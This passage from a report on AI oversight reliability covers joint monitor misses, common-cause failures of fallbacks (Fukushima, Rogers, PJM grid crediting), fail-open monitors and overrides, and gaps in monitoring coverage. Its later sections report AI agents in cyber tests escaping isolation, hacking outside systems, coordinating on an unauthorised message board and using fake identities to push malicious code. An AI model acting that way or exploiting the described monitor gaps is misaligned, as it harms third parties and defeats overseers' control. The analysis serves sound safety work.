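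That mistake could matter in a crisis. Real emergencies are rare and dramatic, so a model may be more likely to think one is an exercise. Whether it would then act more or less carefully is unknown and may depend on the model.

Planted errors avoid part of this problem because the tester chooses which errors the monitor sees. But they may differ from the errors the system would make itself, and testers can use Ghanem's ratio to measure how much that matters only if they also have some of the system's real errors. The best sources of real errors are incident records and actions from ordinary use, provided that people check a random sample of what the monitor allowed as well as what it flagged.

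### Reporting joint misses by severity

An organisation can measure whether its monitors miss more as the damage increases by grading the test cases and running every layer on all of them. The procedure has five steps:

1. Define severity bands before testing, according to the damage an action would do if nothing stopped it. People who haven't seen the monitors' verdicts should assign the cases.
2. Collect far more severe cases than would occur naturally. Include unfamiliar situations and, where possible, errors that the AI system made in ordinary use.
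3. Remove any text that gives away the answer and that the monitors would not see in real use.
4. Run every layer on every case and record each verdict separately, with referral to a human as its own category.
5. For each band, report each layer's misses and the joint misses, with confidence intervals, counting referrals first as catches and then as misses.

Removing giveaways matters because they can hide a monitor's misses. In Yang's data, each action came with a human-written description, and 126 of the 560 descriptions of dangerous actions contained a word that gave the danger away. When Yang showed the descriptions to DeepSeek's judge, its misses in one set fell from five to zero.

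The record should also include the exact model version that returned each verdict. Yang requested one version of an Anthropic judge, but an older version answered 50 of 112 batches, and the change was usually visible only in the log. Changing versions can have a large effect. A newer version of another judge missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions, while its predecessor missed 21. Part of this difference may be a shift towards leniency, since the newer version also raised far fewer false alarms. Yang also ran the two versions under somewhat different conditions.

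People also have to find the errors that monitors are tested against. AISI estimated the miss rate of a monitor for cheating by running it on examples that people had identified by hand, and treated the monitor's counts as lower bounds. The estimated miss rate can still be too low if people tend to overlook the same cases as the monitor.

The table shows how the results might look for two monitors, using invented numbers.

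| Severity | Cases | Missed by A | Missed by B | Joint miss rate if independent | Missed by both | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 400 | 40 | 40 | 1.0% | 12 (3%) | 1.6% to 5.2% |
| Severe | 100 | 15 | 20 | 3.0% | 9 (9%) | 4.2% to 16.4% |
| Extreme | 40 | 10 | 10 | 6.3% | 6 (15%) | 5.7% to 29.8% |

The joint miss rate is higher for extreme cases than for minor ones, and their intervals do not overlap, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. The interval for severe cases overlaps both of the others, so the severe rate could fall between the other two by chance.

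The two monitors both missed 27 of 540 cases, or 5%. This figure doesn't estimate the risk in use, because the testers deliberately included more severe cases than occur in practice. To estimate that risk, the organisation has to weight each severity band by how common it is in use. Suppose that 98% of real errors are minor, 1.9% are severe and 0.1% are extreme, and that they do 1, 10 and 1,000 units of damage respectively. The joint miss rate is then 3.1% if every error counts equally and 9.1% if each counts in proportion to its damage. Using the first rate would therefore understate the expected harm by a factor of nearly three.

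The 40 extreme cases contribute most of the uncertainty. Even if the estimates for the other two bands are exactly right, the damage-weighted rate could be anywhere from about 5% to about 16%, depending on where the extreme band's true joint miss rate falls within its interval. Extra testing should therefore go to the extreme band first, although most real errors are minor.

The weights describe real use, but the miss rates come from test conditions. The organisation should repeat the test with the delays, outdated records and missing data it expects in a crisis, because severity and conditions can each raise the miss rate. In the table, it should count any action that never reaches a monitor as a miss for every monitor, even if it chose not to monitor that action.

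Even a band with no joint misses needs an interval around its joint miss rate. One of Yang's sets had 129 dangerous actions, and no judge missed an action that the rules also missed. That result is compatible with a true joint miss rate of up to 2.8%. An organisation would need about 370 cases with no joint misses to bring that upper limit below 1%. With only 40 extreme cases and no joint misses, the upper limit is 8.8%, so a safety case that claims a lower rate for extreme errors needs other evidence.

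## Testing whether fallback systems survive the event that calls on them

When reviewers and monitors have both missed an error, or have both stopped working, an organisation depends on its fallback. The important figure is how often the fallback fails when it is needed, which is only after something else has gone wrong. Engineers often describe a fallback by its availability, the share of time in which it would work if needed, but that mostly covers times when nobody needs it.

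Suppose a backup is out of service 1% of the time, about 88 hours a year, and the main system fails ten times a year. If the backup's outages are unrelated to the main system's failures, the backup will be unavailable in about one main failure in 100. If three of the ten failures start in a power supply that both systems use, it will be unavailable in about three of the ten. The backup can still be available 99% of the time, because the shared failures may last only a few hours each.

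### The hazard disables the protection

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant lost its outside power when an earthquake struck Japan on 11 March 2011. The reactors shut down within seconds and all 13 emergency diesel generators started as designed, according to the official investigation summarised in World Nuclear News' *Earthquake not a factor in Fukushima accident*. The tsunami then came over the seawall and, according to Suzuki (2026) in *Issues for the Second Independent Accident Investigation*, flooded the underground switchboard and emergency generator.

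At Fukushima Daiichi, the emergency generators would probably have passed a routine test in which engineers disconnect the grid and check whether the generators start, since they did start on the day of the accident. But such a test doesn't simulate flooding, which Japan's nuclear regulator, the NRA, later concluded had caused one of Unit 1's emergency power systems to fail. Anyone designing a better test needs to know the cause of the failure, because a test for earthquake shaking would reveal different weaknesses.

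The blowout preventer under the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig failed in a less obvious way. It sat on the sea floor nearly a mile below the rig, and its last resort was a blind shear ram, a pair of blades meant to cut the drill pipe and seal the well. During the blowout on 20 April 2010, the crew first closed the pipe rams, which seal the space around the pipe. This temporarily stopped the flow. But according to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), it also created a large pressure difference between the inside and outside of the pipe, which made the pipe buckle and bend out of the shear ram's effective reach.

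So the crew's first response probably disabled the last one. Other investigators explain the buckling differently, but if the CSB is right, testing each ram separately could not have revealed the problem. The shear ram's controls also had faults. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB reports unrecognized pipe buckling added to Macondo oil spill* lists two cases of miswiring and two backup battery failures.

### The protection needs what has failed

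On 8 July 2022, more than 12 million customers of the Canadian company Rogers lost mobile, internet or landline service, and many could not make emergency calls. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review, traces the outage to staff who deleted a filter from some routers while tidying the routers' settings. Routing data then flooded the network's core routers, which had no overload limit and crashed within minutes.

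Rogers had a management network for repairing equipment remotely, but it ran over the core network that had crashed. Staff relied on Rogers phones and internet connections to reach each other, so the company had to send out SIM cards from its competitors. Engineers had to travel to the routers. They couldn't read the error logs at first, and they didn't know which of the several changes they had made that night to reverse. They took about 14 hours to find the cause, and the outage lasted 26 hours.

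The change was the sixth of seven phases in an upgrade that Rogers had originally rated as high risk. After the earlier phases went well, a risk algorithm lowered the rating to "Low", so Rogers made the change without laboratory testing or senior approval. The success of the first five phases was weak evidence that the sixth was safe, because the sixth altered something different.

Xona Partners did not consider the shared core a design flaw. Many operators combine their mobile and fixed networks this way to save money, and a shared part can be very reliable. But making the repair tools depend on the core was a flaw, since Rogers needed them most when the core was down.

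### Demand peaks as supply falls

A fallback can also be intact but too small. In December 2022, Winter Storm Elliott brought extreme cold to the eastern United States. Power Magazine reports that the worst of it arrived as winter demand for electricity peaked and power plants were failing in record numbers. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) put unplanned outages at 90,500 megawatts at one time, 13% of the capacity planners had expected in the US part of the eastern grid. FERC (2023) called it the fifth event in 11 years in which cold-weather plant failures endangered the grid.

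PJM, which runs the grid across all or part of 13 states, unexpectedly lost more than 23% of its generating capacity, according to S&P Global. If 1,000 equal plants each broke down 6% of the time, independently of one another, more than 100 would hardly ever be out at once, and 230 would be practically impossible. But cold can freeze equipment at many plants in the same hours, and gas plants compete for fuel with homes that burn gas for heat.

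### The beta factor

Engineers call it common-cause failure when one event disables several units that an analyst has counted as separate. The simplest model of it, which Karl Fleming proposed for nuclear plants in the 1970s, has one extra parameter, β: the share of each unit's failures that come from causes affecting all the units. If each of two identical units fails with probability Q, the chance that both fail is

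βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term is the chance that a shared cause makes both units fail, and the second is the chance that they fail separately at the same time. If each unit fails 1% of the time and 10% of those failures have a shared cause, the first term is 0.1% and the second is 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008%. Both units therefore fail together about 0.11% of the time, roughly 11 times the 0.01% that comes from multiplying the two failure rates.

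| Share of failures with a shared cause (β) | Two units both fail | Three units all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.010% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.020% | 0.010% |
| 10% | 0.108% | 0.100% |
| 30% | 0.305% | 0.300% |

At a β of 10%, buying a third unit reduces the risk of total failure by about 7%. Halving β, for example by putting the two existing units in different buildings, reduces that risk by about 45%.

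The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every unit. It also needs a value for β, which is hard to estimate because joint failures are rare. Engineers often estimate it from records of similar equipment or from a scored checklist of how well the designers separated the units.

For a fallback, a bigger weakness is the model's assumption that shared failures are equally likely every time the units are needed. Suppose an engineer estimates the 0.108% from tests in dry weather, but one real power cut in 20 comes with a flood that disables both generators. The pair then fails in 95% × 0.108% + 5% of power cuts, or about 5.1%. The engineer's estimate is too low by a factor of nearly 50, even if the dry-weather tests measured β perfectly.

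### How PJM now credits power plants

PJM used to make a similar mistake. It pays power plants in advance to be available, through auctions held before each delivery year, so it has to decide how much capacity to credit to each plant. For conventional plants, it multiplied maximum output by the share of time without an unplanned outage. A 1,000-megawatt plant with a 5% outage rate counted as 950 megawatts, whether its outages fell on mild nights or in the worst cold of the year.

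FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions Subject to Condition* (2024) approved a replacement, known as marginal effective load carrying capability, or ELCC. PJM works it out in four steps:

1. It simulates the grid hour by hour under many combinations of weather, demand and plant performance. Graf, in *Resource Adequacy Risk Modeling and Capacity Accreditation in PJM*, gives a total of 40,300 simulated years. Weather records go back to 1993 and plant records to 2012, and the model matches them by temperature, so plants that failed together in past cold spells also fail together in simulated ones.
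2. It adjusts demand until the simulated grid runs short on an average of one day in ten years, and records how much electricity customers go without.
3. It adds a small amount of one type of plant, runs the model again and notes how far the shortfall drops.
4. It divides that reduction by the reduction from adding the same amount of an imaginary plant that never fails.

If 100 megawatts of perfect capacity would prevent 200 megawatt-hours of shortage and 100 megawatts of gas turbines would prevent 118, gas turbines get a rating of 59%. PJM then adjusts each plant's rating based on its own record in hours when shortages are a risk. In a sample calculation, a 500-megawatt coal plant could count for between 335 and 465 megawatts.

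The table shows selected current ratings, from PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction*, alongside the previous ratings and a non-binding projection from PJM's *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings For Period Delivery Year 2028/29*.

| Type of plant | 2028/29 | 2029/30 (current) | 2042/43 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 96% | 96% | 92% |
| Diesel | 93% | 92% | 91% |
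| Demand response (customers paid to use less) | 91% | 90% | 75% |
| Coal | 85% | 84% | 74% |
| Oil-fired turbine | 83% | 81% | 81% |
| Gas turbine that can also burn oil | 79% | 76% | 79% |
| Gas combined cycle | 78% | 75% | 75% |
| Gas turbine | 67% | 59% | 71% |
| Offshore wind | 60% | 65% | 25% |
| Battery or other storage, 4 hours | 59% | 57% | 19% |
| Onshore wind | 34% | 37% | 18% |
| Solar that tracks the sun | 10% | 7% | 7% |

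Turbines that can also burn oil rate 17 points higher than those that can't. To qualify, the owner must be able to run the turbine on its second fuel, stored on site, for 16 hours a day on two consecutive days. PJM chose two days because the severe cold spells of 2014 and 2022 lasted about that long.

The ordinary gas turbine's credit fell eight points in a single year, although PJM's *Update on Inputs for Upcoming FPR/ELCC Run for 29/30 BRA* (2026) lists no rule changes. The same document says that extreme winter demand would be higher in the later year. A plant's credit can therefore fall even if its owner does nothing differently.

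Credit also depends on what else is on the grid. PJM's *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings for Period 2028/2029 through 2042/2043* (2026) explains that wind turbines performed well on 7 January 2014 but less well the next day. As owners build more turbines, fewer simulated shortages fall on days like the first, and a larger share fall on days like the second. Each extra turbine then earns less credit because it tends to perform poorly on the same days as the others. Four-hour storage loses credit mainly because winter shortages outlast the batteries.

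Demand response shows how much a fallback's required hours can matter. Under the old rules, customers had to be ready to cut their electricity use in winter only between 6 am and 9 pm, although some of the risk fell outside those hours. According to PJM's *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings*, PJM has removed that limit and revised its estimate of how much customers can cut in winter. In the 2027/28 auction, PJM bought 7,299 megawatts of demand response, up from 5,531, although the amount offered had hardly changed (PJM, 2025).

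### What the generators objected to

Vistra, a large generating company, complained that the method relied on data too old to reflect improvements. Owners who had protected their plants against cold would wait years to get credit for it, which weakens the incentive to invest. PJM replied that the events that matter are rare. It had region-wide cold weather in only five years between 2012 and 2022, so a five-year window would discard much of the evidence, and good performance in mild winters is weak evidence of performance in severe ones.

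Both arguments have merit. According to PJM's *Continued Discussion on Accreditation Reforms* (2025), the winters of 2013/14 and 2014/15 together made up about half the weight in crediting individual plants. One way of giving recent years more weight would have cut that share to 41% and changed the ratings for coal, gas and nuclear plants by no more than two points. PJM later proposed giving recent performance more weight. Its members voted on that and other packages in August 2025, but none won the required two-thirds majority, according to PJM's *Effective Load Carrying Capability Senior Task Force Monthly Progress Report* (2026).

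Generators also objected to sharing a rating with worse plants. Vistra pointed out that during Elliott, gas-only plants with firm fuel contracts had an outage rate of 13.8%, compared with 33.9% for those without. LSP Development objected to the rule that a new plant inherits the record of its class for the years before it existed. PJM answered that information on which plants had firm contracts was not readily available, and that the adjustment for individual plants would capture their benefit. FERC accepted this, and added that fuel stored on site is easy to measure, while the definition of a firm contract is more ambiguous.

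PJM's independent market monitor criticised the model because its ratings depend on a forecast of which plants will exist, and the auction may select others. PJM tested a plausible mismatch and found that ratings moved by three points at most. The monitor also objected that the method treated four solar farms as a substitute for one gas plant the size of a single farm, although more than half the expected shortage fell at night. FERC replied that the new ratings are still more comparable between plant types than the old ones, and that any errors would probably be much smaller than the known faults of the old method. That is a fair defence of the change, but it doesn't fully answer the monitor, who is right that the ratings show how much of one plant type can replace another only when the substitution is small.

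Ming, Li and colleagues (2025) reviewed PJM's model at PJM's request in *PJM ELCC / RRS Model Evaluation* and suggested that it better capture events lasting several days. They found the model methodologically sound, according to PA Environment Daily (2026). New technology is harder to rate. PJM had less than 500 megawatts of batteries in operation in late 2025 and so had little record to learn from, according to *What ELCC is Telling Us About PJM's Capacity Crunch* (2026) by Advanced Energy United, a clean-energy industry group.

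### Crediting oversight in the same way

The same rule could apply to an AI oversight layer. Its credit would be the expected harm it removes when added to the existing layers, divided by the harm a perfect layer would remove. In the example from section 1, one layer misses 5% of errors normally and 50% in a crisis, leaving an expected harm of 0.55. The table compares three possible additions, again with invented numbers.

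| Added layer | Average miss rate | Harm left | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reviewer who misses 5% normally and 50% in a crisis, independently of the first | 5.45% | 0.25 | 54% |
| The same, but missing exactly the first layer's errors in a crisis | 5.45% | 0.50 | 9% |
| Simple cut-off that misses 20% in all conditions, independently | 20% | 0.11 | 80% |

The cut-off has by far the highest average miss rate of the three. It still ranks best by credit because half of the harm at stake arises in the crisis state, where the cut-off misses far less than the reviewers do.

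Credits for oversight layers can't be added together the way megawatts from different plants can. Each credit is correct only for the stack it was calculated for, so an organisation has to recalculate when it adds or removes a layer. The generators' objections also apply here. A newly improved monitor may warrant more credit than its history suggests, and a new one has no history, so an analyst might provisionally use the record of similar monitors.

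### Monitors that share infrastructure with the model

Many organisations run an AI system and its monitor on the same cloud service. If a fault stops both completely, the AI system can't make new errors, so the shared dependency is harmless or even helpful as far as new errors are concerned. The danger comes from partial faults. The monitor may stop while the AI system carries on, or the AI system may stop halfway through a series of actions, for example after deleting the old records but before writing the new ones.

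If a monitor gives no answer in time, an easily overlooked setting determines whether the software lets the action through (failing open) or blocks it (failing closed). Suppose a monitor that fails open misses 5% of the errors it checks. Its overall miss rate is about 6% if 1% of checks time out, but 43% if a surge in traffic makes 40% time out, even though it is just as accurate on the cases it does check. Failing closed avoids these extra misses but stops the service, so an essential service, such as a hospital's dispatch system, needs a manual route that works without the monitor.

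Some cloud outages have disabled both a service and the tools customers needed to respond. When a fault disrupted much of Amazon's cloud in October 2025, its support centre switched to another region as designed, but customers still couldn't open support cases. According to Amazon, the centre could bypass a system holding account details if that system gave no valid response, but the system returned wrong answers, which locked out legitimate users. A month later, an outage at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, also disabled the check on its login page, so most customers couldn't log in to the control panel they might have used to route around the fault. Neither case involved an AI monitor, but an AI service that relies on such a provider for its logins, monitor and off switch has the same weakness.

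### Backup models

A backup model from the same provider helps if one model fails, but gives little protection against a fault in the provider's login system, a suspended account or an exhausted usage quota. A second provider helps only if the two don't rent the same data centres and the organisation doesn't send requests to both through a single gateway.

Even a separate provider may lack spare capacity when the main one fails, as in Elliott. Suppose one provider handles 60% of a market's traffic and another handles 40% with capacity for 50%. If the first fails and all its customers switch, the second can serve only a sixth of the redirected traffic. A test run when nobody else is switching would still succeed. Reserved capacity can solve this if the contract guarantees it during a general outage.

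The organisation also has to test its monitors on the backup model's errors. As section 4 described, even a newer version of the same AI judge can miss far more than the old one, so replacing either the system or the monitor with an untested substitute may change the miss rate a lot.

### People who no longer practise

Many fallback plans end with staff taking over by hand, which assumes that they still can. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from July 2026, argues that people stay competent to oversee an AI system through practice, and that the system now does the work that used to give them that practice. If so, this is wrong-way risk that builds up slowly, because the better the AI system performs, the less able its staff are to replace it.

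The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, August 2025) studied four centres in Poland where experienced doctors had started to use an AI tool that points out possible growths. In the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, the figure was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors missed about a fifth of the cases they would previously have found.

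The study compares two periods, so anything else that changed between them could explain the drop. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients may also have differed. Only 19 doctors took part, and three months is too short to tell whether the effect would grow or fade with practice. Organisations therefore have good reason to measure the effect in their own staff rather than copy this figure into a safety case. The figure may also understate the problem elsewhere, since these doctors still regularly worked without AI.

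A manual fallback can fail because there are too few staff, even if they are skilled. If an AI system handles 1,000 cases a day and the remaining staff can do 200 by hand, 800 will wait. The *World Economic Forum* piece suggests that workers practise regularly without the system, as pilots must fly without autopilot. An organisation that does this could also time them to learn how many cases they can handle by hand.

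### A checklist and a drill

Before testing a fallback, the organisation should list everything the fallback shares with the system it replaces. The questions below are based on the failures described in this section.

| Shared dependency | Question to answer |
|---|---|
| Place and power | Could one fire, flood or power cut stop both? |
| Cloud region and network | Can staff reach the off switch if the main network is down? |
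| Logins and accounts | Does the fallback need the same login service, payment account or quota? |
| Data | If a record is wrong, will the AI system, monitor and staff all use it? |
| Communications | Can the response team talk without the failed service, and read its instructions? |
| Spare capacity | Who else will call on the same backup or the same staff that day? |
| Endurance | How long can the fallback run, and how long do such events last? |
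| Earlier responses | Could the first emergency action prevent a later one from working? |
| Skill | When did each person last do the work without AI? |

A list will miss dependencies that nobody knows about, so the organisation should then run a drill that cuts a shared dependency, rather than just switching off the main system:

1. Choose one row of the table and disable that item for the AI system, its monitors, the fallback and the response team alike. If the team's chat tool uses the same login service, the team has to manage without it.
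2. Start on a copy of the system if a live test could hurt someone. The copy has to match the real system closely, because a simplified one may lack the very connection that would fail.
3. Interrupt the AI system in the middle of its work, and include some wrong answers and slow responses as well as silence, since fallbacks often start only when they detect a complete failure.
4. Carry out the emergency actions in the order the plan gives, and continue to the last resort even if an earlier step seems to have worked.
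5. Run the drill at the workload expected in a crisis and for as long as a real event could last, with planted errors for staff to find.
6. Record how long it took to notice the failure, to stop harmful actions and to restore the service, and how many cases and planted errors got past the people who took over. An error that the fallback would have stopped, had it started in time, counts as a miss.
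7. Repeat the drill with another row, and again after any change of provider, model or staff. A run of successes should not lower the level of scrutiny for a change that earlier drills never covered.

A few successful drills put only a loose upper limit on a fallback system's failure rate, but one failure can reveal a dependency that years of availability figures would miss.

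## Recording when people suspend or reduce oversight

A successful drill shows that a fallback works if people leave it switched on. But they may override a check that delays urgent work, disable safeguards to find out what a model can do, or drop a precaution that a competitor never took. Measured miss rates don't include these decisions, because testers measure an oversight layer while it is running.

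An analyst therefore needs a second number for each layer: the probability that it is present, meaning that it is switched on and checks the action in question. If a is that probability in a given state, and m is the miss rate when the layer is present, the layer's overall miss rate in that state is

F = 1 − a(1 − m)

The formula assumes that unchecked actions go ahead. Suppose a monitor normally checks 99.9% of actions and misses 5% of the errors among them. In a crisis, it checks 60% of actions and misses 10% of the errors among them. Its overall miss rate is then 5.1% normally and 46% in a crisis. Improving the monitor so that it misses only 5% in a crisis would reduce the 46% to 43%, while keeping it running for 90% of actions would reduce it to 19%. An organisation that measured only m could easily spend its money on making the monitor more accurate when keeping it running would prevent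 more errors.

### Failing open and failing closed

Section 5 described monitors that fail open, letting an action through when a check times out, and monitors that fail closed, blocking it. Neither is always safer. When the power fails, an electric lock on a fire exit should release because people may need to get out, but a lock on a store of dangerous viruses should stay shut.

Whether an AI system should fail open, letting actions proceed unchecked, or fail closed, holding them up, depends on the harm from unchecked errors and the harm from delay. Let p be the chance that an unchecked action is harmful, D the damage it would do, and c the harm from delaying a correct action. The average harm per action is pD for failing open and (1 − p)c for failing closed, so failing closed is safer if pD is larger than (1 − p)c.

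Suppose an AI system sends out ambulances, 1% of its decisions are harmful, and a harmful decision does 10 units of harm while delaying a correct one does 1. When a check times out, the monitor can fail open and let the decision through, which does 0.1 units of harm on average, or fail closed and block it, which does 0.99. It should therefore fail open. If 20% of decisions are harmful in a crisis, failing open does 2 units of harm and failing closed does 0.8, so the monitor should fail closed. If delays also become three times as harmful, failing closed does 2.4 units of harm and the monitor should fail open again. The designers should use estimates for the conditions in which checks tend to time out, which are often not ordinary ones. They can also set different defaults for different actions, such as letting small, reversible ones through and blocking the rest.

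OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule that makes a pause the default response to an unresolved alarm. When automated monitoring finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing in the monitoring system, so a harmful run could continue for about an hour even if everyone meets both targets. The rule depends on an alarm, so it would not by itself stop a run whose monitor had crashed.

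OpenAI has since described faster controls. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), research work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so. The 35 seconds don't include the time people need to notice a problem and decide to give the instruction.

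### Emergency overrides

An emergency override lets someone bypass a check that would otherwise block them. Hospitals, for example, often let a doctor open a restricted patient record in an emergency and review the access afterwards. Overrides are necessary where someone could die if an action is blocked. They also create specific wrong-way risk, because their purpose is to remove a check when the stakes are high, and the person deciding may be under the pressures described in section 3.

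An override can make a system that fails closed less safe than one that fails open. The monitor from section 5 misses 43% of errors in a traffic surge if it fails open, because 40% of its checks time out. Failing closed cuts that to 3%. But if the delays led staff to switch the monitor off in half of all surges, the average miss rate across surges would be 51.5%, because every error would get through in those surges and 3% would get through in the rest.

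A narrower override that let staff release only the actions that had timed out, while the monitor kept checking the others, would do much better, with an average of about 23%. An organisation should therefore record which actions an override released, as well as when it began and ended, who authorised it, which layers it removed and why. The share of errors, or of harm at stake, that a layer covered is more useful than the share of hours for estimating its presence in a crisis. Drills can supply some of this evidence if staff can use the override as freely as they would in a real emergency.

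### Testing dangerous abilities with safeguards off

Developers and government institutes test whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Released models usually have safeguards against such requests, so a test with the safeguards on might show only that they work, not what the model could do for someone who got around them. Anthropic says it is standard to run these evaluations without the models' cyber safeguards.

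This is a good reason to remove a layer, but the layer is then missing when a capable model has been told to attack something. Suppose a filter misses 5% of harmful actions, a monitor misses 10%, and an isolated computing environment fails to contain 1%. If the three fail independently, together they miss 0.005%. With the filter and monitor off, the miss rate is 1%, which is 200 times as high, before counting any increase in the harm at stake.

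During an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards "to allow for full testing of cyber risks". Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. They got past the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

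OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards on purpose. However, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the model that escaped was not being monitored because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). That left isolation as the main safeguard. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised shared message board. A working monitor would have had many chances to detect it.

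The measures that limited the damage came late or from outside the test. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* notes that Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in its defence. A safety case for the original test could not have relied on Hugging Face's defences, because OpenAI neither controlled nor tested them. OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which work could resume.

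The UK's AISI had a separate incident in the same month. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to an AISI statement quoted by Constellation Research, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet in 10 of those runs. There were 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the conditions were deliberately permissive, with internet access on and the filters against cyber misuse off.

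In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that agents also created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The attempt therefore had to get past a human reviewer unconnected with the test. AISI says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. The tested configurations were not commercially available, so the 10 runs in 122 do not estimate how often released products would do this.

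Anthropic has described four other incidents in which one layer was missing by choice and another by mistake. In an outside partner's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic then searched its records for similar cases. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts flagged by a first scan and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or worse severity. This is useful evidence about how rare such incidents were, although the AI reviewer could have missed some.

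In 2024, Anthropic planned to vet partners who needed adjusted safeguards, for example for safety testing, and called this a "compensating control" (Anthropic, 2026). Vetting reduces the risk that a tester will misuse the model, but it would have done little in these incidents, where the testers had legitimate aims and the agents went beyond the task or acted on real targets.

An analyst should treat a test with safeguards off as a separate state, with its own harm at stake. The analyst should set presence to zero for each disabled layer and take the remaining layers' miss rates from tests against models of similar ability. If the case relies on isolation, someone should check the connection before the test begins and keep a monitor running outside the environment. Unlike a refusal filter, a monitor need not interfere with measuring the model's abilities, provided it only observes until there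 is a reason to stop the test.

### Gaps in monitoring coverage

When outside researchers began testing OpenAI's monitoring system, the company was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks (METR, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, October 2026). Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring of all such runs and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol models.

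OpenAI's account from August is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. OpenAI wrote that its earlier monitoring had focused especially on internal use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, though it had not covered every run that used tools. An analyst should therefore estimate the monitor's presence by comparing a full list of runs with the monitor's logs. A policy or a general description of the monitoring is weaker evidence.

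An accurate coverage figure can still mislead if the most dangerous activity goes unmonitored. Blockchain News reported that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents covered more than 99.9% of their traffic, and that the rest came from custom or local setups. If each unmonitored action put 1,000 times as much harm at stake as a monitored one, an unmonitored 0.1% would account for about half of the total. Nobody has published figures on the harm at stake in the unmonitored traffic, and it may be no more dangerous than the rest. The percentage describes coding agents, so it isn't evidence about training runs or evaluations.

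OpenAI requires monitoring only for models above a certain level of ability. This saves money on weaker models, but it relies on the company's estimate of each model's ability, and OpenAI got such an estimate wrong in July. If it underestimates a model again, that model could fall below the threshold and go unmonitored. Monitoring a random sample of runs below the threshold would give some protection against this.

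### Commitments that depend on competitors

In their published safety frameworks, AI companies commit to having certain safeguards in place before they develop or release more dangerous models. Some of these commitments depend on what competitors do. When OpenAI updated its framework in 2025, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

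Under the clause's four conditions, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but in August the company said it would revise the framework.

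Anthropic changed its approach more fundamentally in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

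Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers determine the pace of AI development, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Some of its plans don't depend on what competitors do, such as keeping its current protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons.

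For highly capable models, which could roughly replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, the policy covers these situations:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
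| It has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such an argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed to do so |

The table has no row for a close competitor with weak safeguards. In that situation, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing, so its commitment to delay is weakest when the danger to the world is probably greatest.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had a similar condition. The company wrote that it might adopt the framework's protocols only if other organisations adopted similar ones, because some safeguards benefit society much less unless they are widely used.

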